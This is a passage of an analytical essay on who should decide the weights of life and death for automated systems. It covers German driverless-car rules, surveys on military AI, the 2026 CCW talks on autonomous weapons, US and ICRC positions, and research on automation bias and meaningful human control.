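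The equal treatment option has a weakness too, because it does not specify where the car should go. A car could ignore age by always staying in its lane, choosing at random or saving the larger number, and different people would die under each rule. People may also find it easier to endorse equality in general than to apply it when one of the two people at risk is a child. But an engineer who used the original votes to justify favouring the young would be relying on a preference that many of those voters might reject if asked.

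### The German rules for driverless cars

Germany had already ruled out much of what the Moral Machine measured. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. The rules put human life ahead of animals and property, and in an unavoidable accident they strictly prohibit any distinction between people based on personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution.

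The commission also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, which is close to the constitutional court's position on hijacked planes. Yet it said that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries in general could be justifiable. The two statements are consistent if the choice is made before an accident, when no one knows who will be in danger and a car designed to injure fewer people may lower the risk for everyone. Similarly, McMahan's hundred prisoners all have reason to want the attack that saves most of them. The commission's members did not fully agree on this point, but they did agree that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved, so a car may not save its passengers by mounting the pavement and killing a passer-by.

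The commission was reluctant to set rules for true dilemmas. It said that a driver who swerves and kills one person to save several would be acting unlawfully, but that a court might not find him culpable after considering the circumstances. It doubted that anyone could turn such judgements, made afterwards, into general instructions for a machine.

In 2021 the German parliament put part of this into law when it amended the Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. A vehicle's accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. The act does not specify whether the car should save the larger number of people.

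This process deals with several of the objections to leaving the weights to engineers. The rule is public, elected representatives passed it, and courts can review it. Manufacturers still make many choices that affect who gets hurt, such as how far a car keeps from cyclists, but they are not allowed to decide that a pensioner counts for less than a student. In making the rule, Parliament overrode some of the preferences recorded on the website, including the strong preference for saving the young.

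### What the public thinks of military AI

The Moral Machine has no equivalent for air strikes, but *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of how 9,000 people felt about armed forces using AI. The polling company Ipsos ran the survey in January 2026 in the United States, China, Taiwan, Britain, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

Respondents judged six uses of AI, three lethal and three non-lethal. In each group, the AI advised people in one use, acted with a human involved in the decision in another, and acted alone in the third. Support was consistently higher for the non-lethal uses and fell as the AI did more by itself. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country.

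Jungherr and colleagues still call public opinion on military AI "conditionally permissive". The best predictor of support across the six uses was whether someone thought AI in general was beneficial, followed by how willing they were to see their country use military force. A principled objection to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for fully autonomous killing. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of these people may see military AI as a strategic necessity.

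In the Anthropic dispute, Hegseth appealed to the American people, yet of the six uses in the survey, Americans were least supportive of the one that Anthropic refused to allow. Low support in a survey does not give a company the right to speak for the public, however, and voters may elect a government that disagrees with them on this. If people's views of weapons depend largely on how they feel about AI in daily life, their answers are also a poor basis for deciding how much weight to give civilian lives against a target such as a radar station.

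The survey included no question about how many deaths would be acceptable. Its results could at most support a decision about whether to use such weapons, not the harder decision about whose lives to risk.

### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

Even a well-informed public could not settle the weights for a weapon the way Germans settled them for cars. German drivers, cyclists and pedestrians are mostly represented by the same parliament. If it passed a law requiring cars to hit cyclists first, cyclists could vote against the government and go to court. Civilians in a foreign city can't vote out the government that is bombing them, and they rarely have a chance of a hearing in its courts.

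Tourists and children also use German roads without having a vote there. The rules protect them partly because voters face the same dangers. Motorists are also pedestrians, and their children cross the road, so they have a selfish reason to want a rule that is fair to everyone. Now suppose a country votes on whether its drones may risk the lives of five or twenty foreign civilians in each strike. The higher limit might protect the country's soldiers and shorten the war, but all the additional victims would be people who could not vote. Even if everyone voted in good faith, nothing in the procedure would push them to count those deaths fully.

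Cars and weapons also have different purposes. A driverless car is meant to hurt nobody, and a dilemma arises only when something has gone wrong. An army sends a weapon to do harm and may know beforehand that civilians will die. The German commission defended saving the larger number by arguing that such a rule reduces everyone's risk. That argument does not apply to people who would be safer if the weapon were never launched.

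The comparison is stronger when a country fights on its own territory. Ukrainian voters could debate what risks their army's drones may impose on Ukrainian towns, since some of them live or have family there. But people under occupation might be unable to take part, and they would be in the most danger.

Foreign civilians could have some say if their governments agreed on common limits before a war, when neither side knew which of its cities the other might attack. Their position would then be closer to that of road users, though a country with a large air force can guess that it will do more of the bombing. Such an agreement would also leave out people whose government does not represent them.

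## What states require people to decide

Apart from the treaties on mines, no treaty sets out what a person must decide when an autonomous weapon kills. Governments have argued about such a rule for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts or bans weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. So far they have agreed only on a nonbinding list of points. The United States has a directive for its own forces, and the Red Cross has proposed bans that go further than the list or the directive.

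### The text of 4 September 2026

After three years of talks, a group of experts from CCW states adopted a set of "elements of an instrument" by consensus. Its definition of a lethal autonomous weapon covers any combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

On the last day, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained how the definition applies to targets that people choose in advance, according to a United Nations transcript. If the officers planning an attack choose a particular enemy formation, they have chosen the targets themselves, and a weapon that attacks only that formation seems to fall outside the definition. If they choose a category, such as tanks, and the weapon works out which objects belong to it, the weapon counts as autonomous. The group's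 other points then apply to the weapon, though being autonomous does not make it unlawful.

The most important of these is a requirement of "control and human judgment", which is meant to ensure that attacks comply with the law of armed conflict. States disputed the order of the words. In March the draft still called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Israel objected that this could suggest a person must control the weapon throughout its operation, according to *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a United Nations transcript of the debate. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one kind of control. For example, a boundary programmed into a drone's software controls the drone when nobody is watching it. Human Rights Watch wanted "human" attached to both nouns, but the requirement attaches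 it only to "judgment".

The group also had to decide when people must exercise judgement. In 2025 the chair had asked whether they could do so indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The agreed text apparently allows this. Italy told a meeting the following week that the text lets people exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly", as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records. Turkey recorded its understanding that the text does not require constant direct control and allows a weapon to act within limits a person authorised beforehand. Bangladesh had warned during the debate that the word "indirectly" could make human involvement remote or merely procedural.

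The draft was more specific about what control involves. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists the draft's measures, which included a responsible chain of command, limits on the area, duration and number of attacks, and a way to deactivate the weapon. The draft would also have allowed only a human to change the weapon's targets or mission. Some measures remained, but Austria complained that a few delegations had forced through fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgement in practice, and France said that limits on a weapon changing its own mission were among the points still missing.

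It can also be hard to say which machine the human is supposed to control. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes a network in which one sensor finds a possible target, another node confirms it and a third fires, and these roles change as the battle develops. An officer might supervise the launcher while another part of the network chooses the target.

### The American directive

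The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. The Congressional Research Service says the phrase means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

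Much of the directive concerns decisions that people make long before a battle. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces receive them. Exceptions include weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden attack under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

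The weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get further instructions from an operator. A commander can therefore approve a class of targets in advance, within those limits. In July 2026 people were still debating whether the directive needed changing. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favoured updating the directive's definitions over rewriting them.

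### What the Red Cross would forbid

The ICRC also accepts that people can exercise some of their judgement beforehand. It told the expert group that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Controlling the effects means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them.

But the ICRC thinks nobody should approve certain classes of target in advance. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces would adopt them.

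The second proposal would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, radars and warships. These objects remain military after an officer approves them as targets, whereas an officer who approves "buses carrying troops" in the morning may cause an attack on commuters in the afternoon. The restriction appeared in earlier drafts of the UN text, but the chair had removed it by July.

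| Rule | What people must judge | When they must judge it | Can they approve a class of targets in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN expert text, September 2026 (not binding) | Whether the weapon's use complies with the law of armed conflict | Before or during the attack, directly or indirectly | Apparently yes |
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | How, when, where and why to use the weapon | In reviews before the weapon enters service, and when a commander orders its use | Yes, within limits of time and area |
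| ICRC proposals, August 2026 | Whether they can anticipate and limit the effects of each attack | Before launch, with the ability to intervene afterwards | Only for objects that are military by nature, and never for people |

The ICRC's proposals would have prohibited the attacks reported from Ukraine. A manufacturer says drones killed everyone they found in an area near Bakhmut, which would break the ban on targeting people. The operators who sent a drone to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia would have broken the second rule even before launch, because it limits targets to objects that are military by nature.

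The proposals largely do not change how lives are weighed. A commander who sends a drone to attack tanks must still decide how many civilian deaths to accept for each tank destroyed, and the ICRC does not suggest a number.

### Geneva, November 2026

The expert group had recommended that CCW states endorse its text at their review conference in November and decide what to do next. Many wanted to start negotiating a treaty. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that their number has grown from 42 in September 2025. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the adopted text did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Austria told the preparatory meeting that another mandate only for discussion would resolve nothing.

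Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. It called human control important but wanted each state to choose the "specific forms and methods". The United States praised the agreed text and asked for a multi-year mandate to work out in more detail how existing law applies. It also proposed that states voluntarily share how they apply it. Turkey opposed using the text as the basis for a binding treaty.

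At the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Jurist reported that campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The United States preferred voluntary norms. The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

Løvold (2026), who wanted a treaty, describes the last night of the talks in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft text would have had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected both to negotiating and to the mention of prohibitions. By half past three, the states had agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no mention of prohibitions.

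The expert group will work on this instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will not decide until after that whether it should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the failure to agree on negotiations. Løvold thinks states that want binding rules must now look for them outside the CCW.

Hardly any government opposes human control in principle, but governments disagree about who may define it. For at least the next two years, each state will largely define it for itself, as Russia requested in September, though the law of armed conflict still applies to every attack.

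### How people respond to a machine's advice

None of these rules measures how much thinking the person does. Psychologists have found that people often accept a machine's output without checking it, a tendency known as automation bias.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports an experiment in which students watched gauges during a simulated flight. Some had a computer that alerted them when something needed attention, and it was usually right. When it missed a problem, these students noticed it 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without a computer. When it gave them a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges showed that it was wrong.

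In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a task closer to targeting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, offered some of them advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and let them change their answers. People who knew least about AI slightly distrusted it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Responses also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's self-confidence and what they had heard about the adviser's training and testing.

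The participants were members of the public, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. The study compared people with different levels of knowledge and did not follow anyone through a course, so it cannot show that a little training makes an officer worse. But it gives armies a reason to check how a short course on AI affects their officers before relying on it.

Raising the apparent stakes does not seem to stop people from deferring to machines. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues had people decide whether to fire on targets in a simulated drone mission after seeing them briefly. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, which made them considerably less accurate. Deferring was not absurd, since they were playing a game with unclear evidence, but officers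 often have unclear evidence too.

### What a real decision needs

In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both men on board. The battery's software had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile. The battery's crew approved the launch, but they were poorly placed to catch the error. The British board of inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide and lacked a full picture of what was in the air because some of their communications equipment had not arrived. It also found that their training had focused on recognising standard threats, not on spotting false alarms.

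The roboticist Noel Sharkey set out requirements for human control in *Staying in the Loop* (2016). He wanted commanders to understand the situation around the target at the time of the attack, to think actively about whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and to have enough time to do so. They must also be able to call off the attack quickly.

Time is the easiest of these to check. An officer who needs half an hour to review a target properly can review 16 in an eight-hour shift. If software proposes 100 in that time, the army has to find six more officers, attack fewer targets or give her less than five minutes for each. An Israeli officer told +972 Magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each name. At that rate, he could have reviewed 1,440 in an eight-hour shift.

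More time is useless to an officer who sees only the software's conclusions. If a program marks a man as a fighter because of his phone calls and shows her only the mark and a score of 92, she can do little except agree. She needs the evidence itself, the reasons it might be wrong and preferably something independent, such as live video of the house. She also has to know what kinds of mistakes the program makes. If she has seen it confuse fighters with relatives who borrow their phones, she will look for that mistake.

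People also need to be able to refuse a strike without suffering for it. Suppose an officer's superiors would punish her ten times as severely for sparing a fighter as for approving a strike on a civilian. If she cared only about her career, she would approve any strike where the chance that the target is a fighter exceeds about 9 per cent (1/11). Most officers care about much more than their careers, but this kind of pressure sways even conscientious people when the evidence is unclear. Commanders apply it when they ask why approvals have fallen but never why they have risen.

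In a later experiment, reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer of these errors when they expected to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Applying this in an army would mean reviewing mistaken approvals as seriously as missed targets.

### The case against a human approval

Critics of mandatory approval argue that it can lead to deaths even when the operator is conscientious. Singapore argued in the expert group that when missiles arrive within seconds, an air defence operator is unlikely to have the cognitive capacity to intervene meaningfully. If 20 missiles approach a city within a minute and an operator needs six seconds to judge each one, she can approve only ten interceptions. If each of the other ten missiles kills two people, 20 people die because the rule required her to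 approve every shot.

Air defence is also where approving a class of target in advance is easiest to justify, since few civilian objects fly at a city at the speed of a missile. But the Tornado case shows that an error is still possible when the approved class is sound. Anti-radar missiles were a reasonable class to target, but the system misclassified the jet as one.

People also make mistakes. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer system had correctly recorded the plane as climbing, but the US Navy's investigation found that crew members under stress had reported it as descending towards them. Heller's complaint that critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealised soldier applies well here.

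Adding a person to a good machine can make the result worse. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Few of these experiments resembled combat, but the pattern makes sense because a reviewer who is worse than the program will overrule it in the wrong cases.

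Defenders of human judgement can answer that people are often still better than machines in combat, because so much depends on context. Panama told the expert group that distinction, proportionality and precaution require a great deal of human reasoning. A sergeant may understand that men carrying rifles at a wedding are celebrating, whereas a program trained to recognise rifles may not. This argument rests on the limits of present machines, and better ones could weaken it.

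In *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Artificial Intelligence, and the Problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2021), the political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that working with such systems gradually removes the room people need to act as moral agents. Speed is part of the problem, as is the habit of seeing people as data to process. Her argument does not depend on whether humans or machines are more accurate. If she is right, an officer may remain formally responsible for a killing while losing the ability to take responsibility for it. Schwarz said the November decision in Geneva "threatens human control and human life".

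Her argument is strong against a system that hurries people through hundreds of names, but weaker against an air-defence system that a captain switches on after thinking carefully about what is in the sky. Supporters of human control may not like its other implication, that adding an approval button to a fast system does little to restore the missing responsibility. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame for a system that was largely outside their control, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

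### Catching mistakes and conferring authority

The two sides are partly arguing about different jobs for a human. An army may want someone to catch the machine's mistakes, or it may want the decision to kill to come from someone entitled to make it.

An army can test whether people catch mistakes. In an exercise, it could mix 50 known civilians into the target recommendations that officers review. If the officers reject 45 of them and approve most of the real fighters, the check is worth having. If they reject only two, requiring human review would protect few civilians, and a second program or a better camera might protect more.

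The army could not learn from such a test whether the officers are entitled to approve the rest. If entitlement comes from public office, it depends on whether the state gave them the power to approve, whether they understood what they were approving and whether they must answer for it. Officers could meet all these conditions and still make more mistakes than a program.

An army may need different people to catch mistakes and to decide how many civilian deaths are acceptable. The person most likely to notice a mistake may be a junior analyst who has watched a street for a week and knows that the man on the roof is mending a water tank. She has to look shortly before the strike, because he may not have been there an hour earlier. But she has no particular claim to decide whether destroying a command post justifies killing ten civilians. A general or a minister is better placed to make that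 decision, and it may be better to make it days ahead, when there is time to hear objections.

A person can therefore properly decide how much risk to civilians to accept by approving a class of attacks in advance, if that person knows what the limit on risk means and can be made to defend it. Advance approval gives little protection against a mistake about a particular house. An operator who can stop the weapon at the last moment gives some protection against such a mistake, but has not chosen the limit.

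Existing rules do not clearly assign responsibility for setting limits on civilian harm or for stopping individual strikes. Under the American directive, senior officials review whether a weapon will work as intended and comply with the law. They can do this without deciding how many civilian deaths to accept in order to destroy a tank. The UN text allows indirect human control, which could mean a minister setting a limit on civilian deaths or an engineer setting a confidence threshold. A state could remove some of the doubt by requiring a named official to approve the limit on civilian harm for each class of target, with an expiry date. It could also require that a second person with current information be able to stop each strike when there is time.

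Inspectors could then look at how often the second person rejects a recommendation. If a unit has reviewed 1,000 recommendations and rejected none, the inspectors should find out whether the software is extraordinarily good or nobody is checking it.
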